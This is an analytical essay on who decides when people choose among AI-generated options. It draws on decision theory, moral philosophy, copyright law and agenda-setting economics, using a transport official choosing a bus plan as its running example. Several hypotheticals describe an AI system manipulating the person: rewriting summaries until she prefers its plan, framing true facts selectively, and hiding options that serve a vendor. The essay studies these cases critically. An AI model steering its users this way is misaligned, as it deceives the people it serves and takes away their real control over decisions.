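# Choosing among AI-generated options: who makes the decision, and who feels they did

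## The stages of a decision and the feeling of having made it

People now make many decisions by choosing among options that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has generated. A phone offers three short replies to a message and its owner taps one. A manager asks a chatbot for a strategy, gets several and picks the second. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself, proposes a way to analyse some data and waits for approval. Each time, the person takes the last step and usually regards the decision as their own. Whether they are right depends on what came before that step and on what "their own" means.

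The economist Herbert Simon divided decisions into four phases, which *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) lists as intelligence, design, choice and review. These are, roughly, noticing that something needs a decision, working out possible courses of action, selecting one, and looking back at it. Decisions with AI-generated options need a finer division, because "design" covers several jobs that different parties can now do. The steps are then setting the goal, generating options, filtering them down to a few, ordering and wording those few, recommending one, selecting one, approving it so that it takes effect, and explaining the choice afterwards.

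Real decisions are less orderly than the eight stages. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), writing about organisations, treat a decision as a commitment to action and doubt that such commitments always appear as a distinct, identifiable choice. People also tend to change their goals once they see the options. The stages are useful mainly for asking who did which job.

### An official, 20 plans and a signature

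Suppose a bridge will close for eight weeks of repairs, and an official in a city transport department must choose a plan for the buses that cross it. She gives an AI system the goal of keeping journey times down within a fixed budget. The system drafts 20 plans and shows her three. Plan A sends the buses round by the ring road, plan B runs shuttles to either end of a footbridge, and plan C hires a ferry. The system's lean, meaning the option it recommends and argues for, is plan B. She reads all three, selects B and signs it. She never sees the other 17 drafts, one of which would have moved the closure to the summer, when the schools are shut.

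The table sets her case beside two other common ones.

| Stage | Suggested reply to a message | The official's bus plan | Agent proposing a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Person, rarely in words | Official, in one sentence; the system fills in the detail | Person |
| Generating options | System | System (20 drafts) | System |
| Filtering | System | System (20 down to 3) | System, often down to one |
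| Ordering and wording | System | System | System |
| Recommending | Usually nobody | System (plan B) | System |
| Selecting | Person | Official | System, if it proposes only one method |
| Approving | Person, by sending | Official, by signing | Person |
| Explaining afterwards | Usually nobody | Official, perhaps in the system's words | Either |

The goal row can be read in more than one way. "Keep journey times down" could refer to the average journey or to the longest one, and a plan that adds three minutes on average may add 25 for one housing estate. The system has to choose a reading before it can rank the options, so it decides part of the goal. Selecting and approving are also different stages. The official does both with one signature, but a person facing an agent's single proposal can only approve it or send it back.

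A person who has sole control of a stage may still not do the work it involves. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a writing tool with a separate approval step, in which writers asked for a suggestion, previewed it in grey and accepted it with a deliberate action. The paper recommends such steps because writers may otherwise adopt text without fully registering it, but acknowledges that the step does not prevent all loss of ownership.

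Engineers were dividing work between people and machines in this way well before chatbots. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At the lowest, the human does everything unaided. At the next, the computer offers a full set of decision alternatives, so generating options ranks as almost the lightest form of automation. That seems fair if the set is full, but the official saw only three of 20 options, and the 20 were only a sample of what the city might have done. The paper also separates four functions that a machine can take over (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it), so assigning a single level to a whole process can mislead.

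A recent scheme for labelling AI-assisted texts has a similar difficulty. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) usefully separates who generated a text from who controlled its production, and grades control from fully human to largely autonomous. The scheme would probably place the official's case one step short of largely autonomous, at "AI-dominant production with human selection or approval". That seems right as a summary, but it does not record that she set the goal and took no part in the filtering.

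The option set is the alternatives that reach the person, including "none of these" if the system offers it. The related term in decision theory is "alternative set", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for a collection of mutually exclusive options. A theorist can stipulate what is in the set, but in an office somebody has to build it. Twenty drafts allow 1,140 different shortlists of three, and the official saw only one. Her option set is larger than three if she may edit the plans, say by adding a rush-hour ferry to the shuttles. It is larger still if she may ask for more drafts, though she would first have to suspect that something was missing.

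### Three questions about one signature

Someone who asks whether the official made the decision could be asking whether she felt that she decided, whether her judgement affected the outcome, or whether others should hold her responsible for the decision. People easily slip from one of these questions to another.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes nearly the same distinctions in its entry on the sense of agency, which is a person's experience of controlling their actions and, through them, events around them. The entry separates this experience from the facts of who did what, and from judgements about those facts. People can feel they did something they did not do, or do something without feeling responsible for it. A court's verdict is a judgement of agency made by other people, and it can contradict what the defendant reports.

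Sense of agency is still a little too broad for the official's case. The same entry gives the example of clicking a button on a travel website to organise a trip abroad, which links control over the finger's movement to control over a much more distant goal. The official certainly feels in control of her pen, but felt authorship matters more here. Felt authorship is a person's belief or feeling that a decision or piece of work is their own. The nearest term in psychology is "decision-level agency", the experience of originating and committing to one's own decisions. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) distinguishes it from the experience of moving one's body and the experience of causing effects, and finds it almost absent from current research.

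Kong's definition combines originating an option with committing to it, but a person who chooses among machine-made options only commits. The official did not originate plan B. She did originate her intention to adopt it, and perhaps that is enough for her to feel that she made the decision.

People get the feeling of having decided at different stages. One user in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) asked for grass, got a Swedish lake, and still saw the decision as hers because "I'm the one who decides whether I want to keep it". Some of the writers in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) felt in control because they chose when and how to ask the AI for text, others because they edited what came back. The title refers to an egg that the cook did not have to add, though adding it was enough to make the result feel homemade.

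A menu can also reduce people's feeling of ownership. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), which treats agency, control, ownership and authorship as four separate feelings, reports that some people felt little ownership of what they had made because AI-written multiple-choice options had steered them.

None of these reports shows how much effective control the person had, meaning how far the outcome would have differed if their own judgement had been different. We can gauge this by holding the system, the option set and the rules fixed, changing only the official's judgement, and asking whether the city would end up with another plan. If she had thought ferries more dependable than shuttles, she would have signed C, so she had some control. If she had thought the closure belonged in the summer, she would still have ended up with A, B or C, unless she rejected all three and asked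 for more. Control therefore comes in degrees, and the option set limits it.

An official who accepts a good recommendation but would have rejected a bad one has as much control as one who overrules the system. This makes effective control hard to observe, because it depends on what the official would have done if the recommendation had been different.

Small changes to the story can make the three answers differ. Suppose the finance office has already paid for shuttles and will run plan B whatever she signs, but nobody has told her. She compares the plans for an afternoon, selects B for good reasons and feels strongly that the decision was hers, though she has no effective control. The same would be true if A, B and C were the same plan worded three ways.

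Suppose instead that she spent the previous month writing the criteria, such as which neighbourhoods come first and how long a detour a hospital patient can bear. The system drafts plans to fit those criteria, she signs its top recommendation within a minute, and she tells a colleague that the computer chose. Yet different criteria would have produced a different plan. She shaped the decision at the goal stage but doesn't feel that she did, perhaps because nothing in that last minute resembled deciding.

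Someone can be responsible for a decision that she neither controlled nor felt she made, and the reverse is also possible. If she signs B unread in a pile of 30 papers, she feels no authorship and her views on buses don't affect the choice. The council would still be right to treat the plan as hers, because reading it was her job. In another case, she weighs the plans with care, but the system has wrongly reported that the footbridge can carry the crowds. She feels that she decided, and she would have signed another plan had she weighed them differently, but few people would blame her for a resulting accident on the footbridge.

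People who use AI agents may give their approval before there is a decision to approve. *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission discussion platform, describes a hypothetical user who tells an assistant to handle an inbox for the week. The agent judges one message urgent and sends a reply that commits the user to a meeting or a financial arrangement. The user authorised the agent and is still formally the author of that decision, but did not make it.

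The mismatch between feeling and control also occurs outside invented cases. Drawing on earlier psychological research, Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) write in *Rethinking personhood and agency* that people often feel in control when they have none. They also report that people who see an AI system as more of an agent tend to feel less agency themselves, even when their objective control has not changed.

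### Picking and choosing

So far the official has had reasons for preferring one plan to another, but people in her position often have none. In "Picking and Choosing", published in the journal *Social Research* in 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser define choosing as taking an option because of "the differences in one's preferences" (quoted by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Picking vs. Choosing*). Picking is selecting an option when no such differences exist.

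In her later essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of sweets that look identical. You may take only one, you would rather have one than none, and you have no reason to prefer any of them. She quotes Leibniz, who held that there can be no choice between wholly indifferent things because choice requires a reason, yet people still take a sweet.

In Ullmann-Margalit's account, people pick when the reasons for each option balance, however much is at stake. The options can still differ. Pettigrew, reviewing *Normal Rationality*, a collection of her essays, notes that people also pick when the differences they know of are irrelevant to value, or when they do not know the differences. The official could easily be in that position. The three plans may have very different effects on traffic in the side streets, but if the summaries describe each of them as quick, affordable and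 popular, she can't tell them apart and can only pick. A colleague who had read the full drafts would have chosen on the basis of those differences.

*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses a harder, related case, in which there are reasons for each option but they don't settle the matter. The ferry spares the side streets and the shuttles cost less, and the official can't find a way to weigh one advantage against the other. She isn't exactly indifferent, but her reasons don't determine which plan to choose.

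Picking can be a legitimate way to decide. Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification and that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances. Sunstein thinks it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick, since picking is easier and simpler. One natural justification for a pick is that the options really are on a par and someone has to act. That justification fails if the summaries merely made the plans look equal, in which case the fault lies at the wording stage.

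People who face many ties often adopt a rule for breaking them. Pettigrew describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup, and points out that an observer would be wrong to infer a preference for that can. An official with no view of her own may likewise adopt the rule of taking whatever the system recommends. She is then picking among bus plans, but she may be choosing to rely on the system, perhaps for the good reason that its plans for earlier closures worked. The rule is hers, but the resulting plan depends on which way the system leans, so the city would have a ferry if the system had leaned towards C.

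She may even have kept effective control without using it, if a firm opinion about ferries would have led her to break the rule. Her signature on plan B would look the same in the file whether or not she had weighed the three plans.

Societies sometimes set tie-breaking rules on purpose. In Pettigrew's account of Ullmann-Margalit, the presumption of innocence is one such rule. On this account, it settles evenly balanced cases, keeps individual judges and juries from settling them haphazardly, and favours acquittal because people would rather acquit wrongly than convict wrongly. An office whose staff break ties by taking the machine's recommendation has a similar rule, though possibly nobody decided to adopt it.

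## The case that the person who chooses still decides

Long before AI systems existed, people chose from options that others had prepared. A minister approves one of three courses of action set out by civil servants. A patient chooses between the operation and the course of drugs that her surgeon offers. A judge usually chooses between the orders that the two sides have requested. Few people would deny that the minister, the patient and the judge made these decisions. If choosing from prepared options counts as deciding in these cases, it is hard to see why it would not count when software prepares the options.

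The chooser can also refuse. The transport official can turn down plans A, B and C and write one herself, so she never has to sign a plan she thinks is worse than her fallback. But several plans may be better than her fallback, and her veto doesn't determine which of them she gets. Political scientists use agenda-setting models to work out how much a proposer can gain from this. How good her fallback is depends partly on how much time she has. If the bridge closes on Monday, her fallback may be no buses at all.

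Leaving the search to someone else can be rational, because thinking of options takes time and people tend to stop early. Suppose the official would have thought of four plans herself, and the system's 20 are on average no better than hers. If quality varies at random, the best of all 24 plans is among the system's 20 five times in six. But AI widens her choice only if the system filters the 20 by criteria she would accept. If it picked its three at random, she would be choosing from three plans instead of four, and would on average do slightly worse than alone. She could also add her own four plans to the list, which takes some time but can only improve the best option on it.

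### Who decides what in programming

When people program with an AI agent, they decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The study covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified them as planning or execution, and credited each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions set the aim, the general approach and the point at which the job would be finished, while execution decisions covered details such as the wording of the code and the files to edit. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

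The results for expertise also support the view that the person who chooses still decides. A typical instruction from an expert led Claude to take 12 actions and write 3,200 words, against five actions and 600 words for a novice, so experts handed over more work with each instruction. Yet on similar tasks, sessions by users of at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. This is a correlation, and the model that rated expertise read the same transcripts as the one that judged success. Still, it fits the idea that someone can delegate nearly all the execution and keep a real influence on the result.

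It is less clear how much of the planning came from the users. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a check on the model's. The method also credits each decision to only one party. If Claude suggests three approaches and the user takes the second, the method can't record both that Claude generated and filtered the options and that the user selected one. Some of the 70% may therefore be users choosing among options Claude offered. The summary also does not fit the sessions in which Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions and took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about 10 on average.

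### Responsibility without alternatives

The decision may still have been the official's, even if she had very few options. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) gave a reason to think so in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, where he argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. Jones would have given in if he hadn't already decided, but he acts because of his earlier decision, not the threat. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

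Frankfurt changes the story because an objector can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat. In the new version, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide on anything else, Black would use a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain to change the decision. Black never has to intervene, because Jones decides on that action by himself. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems exactly as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt's explanation is that removing Black from the story would not change what Jones did or why he did it. He argues that a fact that does not help explain an action should not affect how we judge the person who performed it.

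Frankfurt notes that a machine could do Black's job, so the case transfers easily to an AI system. Suppose the system monitors how the official reads and, if she were about to sign plan A or C, would rewrite the summaries until she preferred plan B. She prefers B from the start because the footbridge is close to the hospital, so the system rewrites nothing. On Frankfurt's argument, she is fully responsible for signing B. It also seems natural to say that she made the decision, since her own reasons led to it. But she had no effective control over which plan the city got, because any other judgement would also have led to B. Frankfurt accepts this about Jones, writing that his action "is not up to him". His argument therefore supports the claim that the official is responsible for the choice, but not that her judgement made a difference to the outcome.

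Frankfurt replaces the old principle with a narrower one, under which a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. This gives a test for the summer closure that the official never saw. If she would have signed B even with the summer plan in front of her, its absence does not reduce her responsibility. If she thinks B is a poor plan and signs it only because the system shows her nothing better and her office does not let her refuse, she has an excuse. The two cases may be difficult to tell apart. Frankfurt admits that it would be very hard for anyone to know which motive led the threatened Jones to act.

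Philosophers have objected to the example itself. Uzquiano, in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, describes the objection that a "flicker" of an alternative remains, because Jones could at least have begun to decide differently and so triggered the device. Defenders of the example reply that this flicker comes before any deliberate decision and is too slight to ground responsibility. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects that the cases require something that could cause an agent to perform an action he cannot avoid, which she thinks is inconsistent with our concept of acting. Both objections can be raised against the bus example. The official had an alternative after all if she could have resisted the rewritten summaries. If nobody could resist them, it is doubtful whether signing would have been her act.

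### Control as responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of control on Frankfurt's idea. Fischer had already argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can still agree that responsibility doesn't require control. In their 1998 book of the same title, he and Ravizza distinguish regulative control, which includes the power to bring about something else, from guidance control, which does not. They imagine a learner driver who steers to the right in a car with dual controls. The instructor would have taken over if she had steered any other way, but he didn't need to. She had guidance control of the car, although she could not have made it go anywhere else.

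Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action be the person's own and moderately responsive to reasons. To meet the second condition, she must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and intelligible pattern, and be capable of acting on them. She is capable of this if, in at least one possible situation, the same process would lead her to do otherwise because she had sufficient reason to. The test keeps the actual process fixed and varies the reasons, so it leaves out Black, the driving instructor and any other standby device.

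Suppose the official had read in the summary of plan B that the footbridge has no step-free access. If she would have counted that against the plan, and in some such case would have signed a different one, she had guidance control over her signature, even though 17 drafts were missing.

The results are different if she signs B unread in a pile of 30 papers. She is then signing whatever is in the pile, and no fact about the footbridge could affect whether she signs. Fischer and Ravizza can still hold her responsible by tracing the signature back to an earlier point, when she decided not to read and could see why she should. An official who always takes the system's recommendation is somewhere in between. She responds to reasons for and against trusting the system, such as a run of bad plans, but not to reasons for and against ferries. She guides her reliance on the system but has much less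 control over the plan.

Under this theory, guiding a consequence also requires that the path from the action to the result be sensitive to the action. This matters if the finance office has already paid for the shuttles. If the city runs them because she signed, and the finance office would have intervened only if she had signed something else, she guides the outcome as the learner guides the car. If the shuttles run whatever the paperwork contains, she guides only her own signing.

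The requirement that a person be able to act on a reason is easy to meet. An official who noticed every fault in the system's plans, but would overrule it only for the gravest, could count as reasons-responsive. So reasons-responsiveness shows that someone took part in a decision as a reasoner, but not how often her reasoning would have changed the result.

### When the system supplied the reasons

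The system listed plan B and also generated arguments for it, so the official's reasons may not have been independent of the system. Those arguments may have produced the preference that both theories treat as hers.

Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), is the best-known form of this worry. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum weighs and responds to reasons as Fischer and Ravizza require. In the first, neuroscientists produce his mental states from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing gave him the same character, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly doesn't deserve blame in the first case, and he finds no difference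 between neighbouring cases that would make Plum blameworthy in only one of them. He concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't blameworthy either, and that determinism rules out this kind of responsibility.

The first part of this argument is enough for a critic of AI-made options to make their case. Suppose the system has learned from the official's past decisions that she agrees to anything that helps hospital patients, so it focuses its summary of plan B on the hospital. Every sentence is true, and after checking the facts she agrees and signs. She would also have responded to reasons against the plan, but the system determined which reasons she saw.

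Michael McKenna's 2008 reply runs Pereboom's sequence backwards. He argues that we should at least be unsure whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, and if neighbouring versions really don't differ, we should be equally unsure about the manipulated one. By the same reasoning, if a colleague's persuasive memo would leave the decision with the official, so does the system's summary. The reply is consistent, but accepting it means accepting that some thoroughly manipulated choices may be the chooser's own, which many will find hard.

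Other replies look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary influence. Fischer and Ravizza can draw it with their requirement that the process behind a decision be the person's own. They say a person makes the process her own by taking responsibility for it, which includes accepting, on appropriate evidence, that others may fairly praise or blame her for the results. An official who knows that the system's summaries favour one option, and has decided how much to discount them for it, has arguably taken responsibility for the way she now decides. An official who believes the summaries are neutral has not taken responsibility, because she is mistaken about what the process is.

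It also seems wrong to treat all argument as manipulation. Ministers change their minds when advisers give them good reasons, which is usually what advisers are for. The important question is whether the persuasion depends on the merits. If she would have signed C had the system favoured the ferry and written an equally convincing case for it, her reasons followed the system's preference, however carefully she weighed them. If she would still have insisted on the shuttles, she chose them on their merits. This reply is more useful than the others because it raises a question that an experiment can answer. Researchers have tested it with expert analysts by secretly giving their AI agent a preference.

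### Selection as authorship in copyright law

Lawyers have had to deal with a narrower question, whether someone who prompts a machine and selects one of its outputs is the author of that output. The fullest official U.S. answer is the Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, which the agency published in January 2025 after receiving more than 10,000 comments.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. Prompts convey ideas, and copyright protects only how someone expresses them. To illustrate, the Office entered a long prompt for a cat in glasses reading the Sunday newspaper. The system followed some instructions, ignored others, and filled in details the prompt left out, including the cat's breed and pose and a human hand holding the paper. The same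 prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office compared revising a prompt hundreds of times to rerolling dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them.

Some commenters argued that choosing is creative in itself, a theory known as "authorship by adoption". It goes back to a 1951 appeal about engravings, in which the court held that if a clap of thunder startled a copyist into making an accidental variation, he could adopt it as his own. A publishers' association compared someone who keeps prompting until the output is right to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Office rejected the theory, quoting the view of the Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia Law School, that "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". The law professor Daniel Gervais compared the user to a shopper who wants a picture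 of an elephant at sunset and does not become its author by finding one in a gallery.

Photography is the best precedent for the view that the person who chooses still decides. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait photograph, although the defendant had argued that a machine had produced it. Photographers also routinely take many frames and keep one, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera doesn't decide when the animal walks past. The US Copyright Office answers that the 1884 photographer posed the sitter and arranged the costume and light, and that the wildlife photographer chose the angle, place and exposure. The distinction is reasonable, but it fits a studio portrait better than a street snapshot, where much of the skill may lie in recognising the good frame afterwards.

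People have a stronger claim to authorship when they curate AI-generated material than when they accept one output whole. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that a person who selects and arranges such material creatively can own copyright in the arrangement. It applied this view to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that combined AI-generated images with human-written text, but it did not protect the individual images. Arranging only two or three elements is usually not enough for copyright. Using tools to select and regenerate parts of a picture may also give a person enough control to qualify, depending on the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI generated works?* (2025) cites the image *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which was registered on the basis of selection and arrangement. By analogy, an official who built a bus plan from parts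 of several drafts would have a better claim to be its author than one who signed plan B unchanged.

Other countries give selection more weight. Japanese guidelines from 2024 list the number of attempts and the user's selection among several outputs as factors in deciding whether copyright exists. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man who had used more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments was the author of the output.

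American courts have only partly settled who counts as the author of an AI-generated work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its author. An appeals court held in 2025 that the author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court did not rule on Thaler's other argument, that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), a pending Colorado case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, may show how far a human user can claim copyright.

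Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state fair's digital art competition in 2022. He entered at least 624 prompts, and he compares his use of AI to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. It adds that at each stage he could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again. The Office would probably have let him register his own later changes, but he refused to disclaim the part Midjourney generated.

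Allen's case helps separate deciding from making. If each prompt returned four images, as in one of the government's examples, he chose from about 2,500. His taste determined which of them went to the fair, so he had a good deal of effective control over that choice. But 12 yes-or-no answers can single out one image among 2,500, and specifying everything in the picture would take far more. Someone who buys a painting decides what hangs on the wall without having painted it, and the official can likewise decide on plan B without being its author. Copyright law therefore gives little reason to deny that choosers decide, though it does give a reason to doubt them when they regard the content as their own work.

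The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling on Allen's claim in the second or third quarter of 2026, and his motion was still pending in July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Even a clear ruling may apply narrowly, because the government's lawyers stress that the case does not concern the newer models, released since early 2025, that let users revise an image step by step in plain English.

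## The case that whoever makes the options decides

Around 1960, political scientists who wanted to know who ran an American city often studied its public decisions to see who proposed what, who objected and who won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought this missed half of the subject, because some issues never come up for decision at all. Their article "Two Faces of Power" (1962) criticised Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961). According to Clarence Stone's 2006 retrospective, the article offered an alternative both to pluralists such as Dahl, who thought power was widely spread, and to elitists, who thought a few people held it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for keeping actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

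The file on the bus plans contains plans A, B and C, the official's notes on each, and her signature. It omits the summer closure, so anyone who studied it would conclude that she made the decision.

### A free choice between 7, 7.5 and 8

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local referendums on public spending. Someone such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, spending reverts to an amount set by law. The proposer, or agenda setter, knows what the voters want and would like to spend as much as possible. Because nobody else may make a proposal, the voters can't hold out for the budget they most want.

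The same reasoning applies to one person choosing from a menu. Suppose the official must decide how many shuttle buses to run each hour. She thinks 4 would be ideal, and she minds a bus too many as much as a bus too few. If she approves nothing, there will be no buses. The company that supplies her AI system also runs the buses and wants 8, so it has set the system to show only plans with 7, 7.5 or 8.

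| Buses an hour | Distance from her ideal | Improvement on no buses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (if she approves nothing) | 4 | 0 |
| 4 (not shown) | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |

She picks 7. Nobody has forced or deceived her, and it is the best plan she was offered. She is slightly better off than with no buses, but she has gained only a quarter of what she could have, and the city will run nearly twice as many buses as she thinks it needs.

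Her veto guarantees only that the result is within four buses of her ideal, which allows any number from 0 to 8.

How much the veto protects her depends on the fallback. If the city already ran three buses an hour, she would refuse anything above five, because six would be further from her ideal of four than three is. In general, if her ideal is *v* and the fallback is some lower number *q*, she will accept anything up to 2*v* − *q*. Each bus fewer in the fallback lets the company propose one more, so the veto protects her least when the fallback is poor and she most needs a plan.

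Romer and Rosenthal draw some odd conclusions from this. School districts in Oregon could raise a certain amount of tax without asking voters, and the amount depended on a figure from 1916. The model predicts that districts with a high 1916 figure will spend less, because their voters can reject a budget without closing the schools. It also predicts that the worse an old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the highway department can get voters to approve, even though the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how large the new one should be. Romer and Rosenthal also suspect that "zero-base" budgeting, under which an agency must justify its whole budget from scratch, could make agencies more powerful, since legislators would compare each proposal with no service at all.

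The company could have shown only the plan with eight buses. The official would then have been indifferent between accepting and refusing, and in the model an indifferent official accepts. By adding 7 to the menu, the company gave up a bus an hour. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) suggests why a proposer might do this. If the official's ideal turned out to be 3.6, she would refuse 8 and 7.5 but accept 7. A menu therefore protects a proposer who is unsure what the chooser will accept. Under some conditions, the proposer's best menu includes everything between the status quo and its own ideal, and the chooser then often gets exactly what she wants.

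This is encouraging for choosers, but it depends on the proposer not knowing their preferences. A system that has learned the official's preferences from years of her decisions has less need to offer her a generous menu.

Groups may be in a weaker position than individuals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. Provided voters' preferences meet a condition that is common when policies have several dimensions, the setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters foresee this. A different majority can support each step. The official can't be led this way if her preferences stay the same, because each step would have to be an improvement by her own standard.

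### Why a busy official approves what she is sent

In practice, the official usually knows less about a plan than whoever prepared it, although the setter model assumes she knows exactly what each plan involves. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use this difference in knowledge to explain why formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective influence over what is decided) are often held by different people. Shareholders have limited control over their board, for example, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

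In the model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look alike at first. At least one would be very bad for each party, so neither wants to choose blindly. Both investigate, and each learns either everything or nothing. If the principal succeeds, she takes her favourite project whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends his own favourite. The principal could overrule him, but she approves it because it is on average better for her than doing nothing and much safer than guessing.

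Suppose the official has time to investigate one plan in five properly, and the AI system identifies its top-ranked plan nine times in ten. That plan is also her favourite 60% of the time and is worth nothing to her otherwise. She then makes 20% of the decisions on her own information and approves the system's recommendation in 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither has enough information to choose, so no plan is adopted. On average she gets 63% of the value of her favourite plan, compared with 20% if she refused everything she hadn't checked. Approving is clearly sensible, but in 29% of cases she approves a plan she would not have chosen had she known more.

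She also has less reason to check a better system. With these figures, a successful investigation adds on average 46% of the value of her favourite plan. If the system found its top-ranked plan 95% of the time and that plan was her favourite 90% of the time, a successful investigation would add only 14.5%. So the system gains real authority as it improves, even though her formal powers don't change.

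Overload has the same effect. If she has so many plans to approve that she can investigate only one in 50, the system's recommendation settles 88% of them. Aghion and Tirole also show that people investigate less when a decision is urgent, and sometimes approve without checking at all. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), organisations need to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

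*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Interviews with workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) suggest that this already happens in some workplaces. The health workers treated evaluating and overriding AI output as a normal part of their job, but in the management cases, employers expected people to follow the system and justify any departure from it. One worker said that "the AI recommendation becomes the starting point", and another described a weekly visit from someone who checked that staff were following the system properly. A handful of interviews can't show how common this is, but they do point to a pressure that the basic model leaves out. The official may sign a plan she knows is poor to avoid having to explain herself.

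### Giving the final say to a person or an AI

Aghion and Tirole think organisations may have a good reason to accept some loss of control. Agents work harder when they are less likely to be overruled, so a manager who is too busy to interfere may get better proposals. People who work with software may also need this encouragement, though the software itself does not.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to this situation. An organisation gives the final say either to a human employee or to an AI. The AI looks for the option that is best for the organisation, and sometimes fails to find it. The employee looks for the option they like best, which takes effort. Whoever has the final say chooses, or accepts the other's suggestion if their own search failed.

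To apply their equations, suppose that without AI the official would always find out what each plan involves, and that her favourite plan is worth 90% as much to the city council as the council's own favourite. The council then buys an AI that finds the council's favourite half the time. That plan is worth half as much to the official as her own favourite. On the simplest assumption about how much she dislikes effort, her investigations now succeed 75% of the time if she has the final say, and 50% of the time if the AI has it.

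- **If she has the final say,** the council gets 90% of the possible value in three-quarters of cases. In the rest, it gets the full value half the time, for an average of 80%.
- **If the AI has the final say,** the council gets the full value half the time. In the other half, the official has a usable plan only half the time, so the average is 72.5%.

Both figures are below the 90% the council had before it bought the AI, because the official has started to "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it. If the AI has the final say, it must succeed about 89% of the time to improve on having no AI.

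The model therefore implies, strangely, that an organisation may do best with an AI that is less reliable than it could be, so that the employee stays alert. It may even want an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid its recommendations. These results depend heavily on how much effort responds to incentives, which the paper doesn't measure, and a conscientious official might investigate just as hard either way. Still, the model gives a reason to care about formal authority even when real authority is elsewhere, because an official with the final say has more reason to investigate than one without it, although less than if there were no AI system.

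### The illusion of opting

These models take people's aims as given, but someone choosing a career or a country to live in may not yet know what they want. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI systems can then shape people's aims as well as their options.

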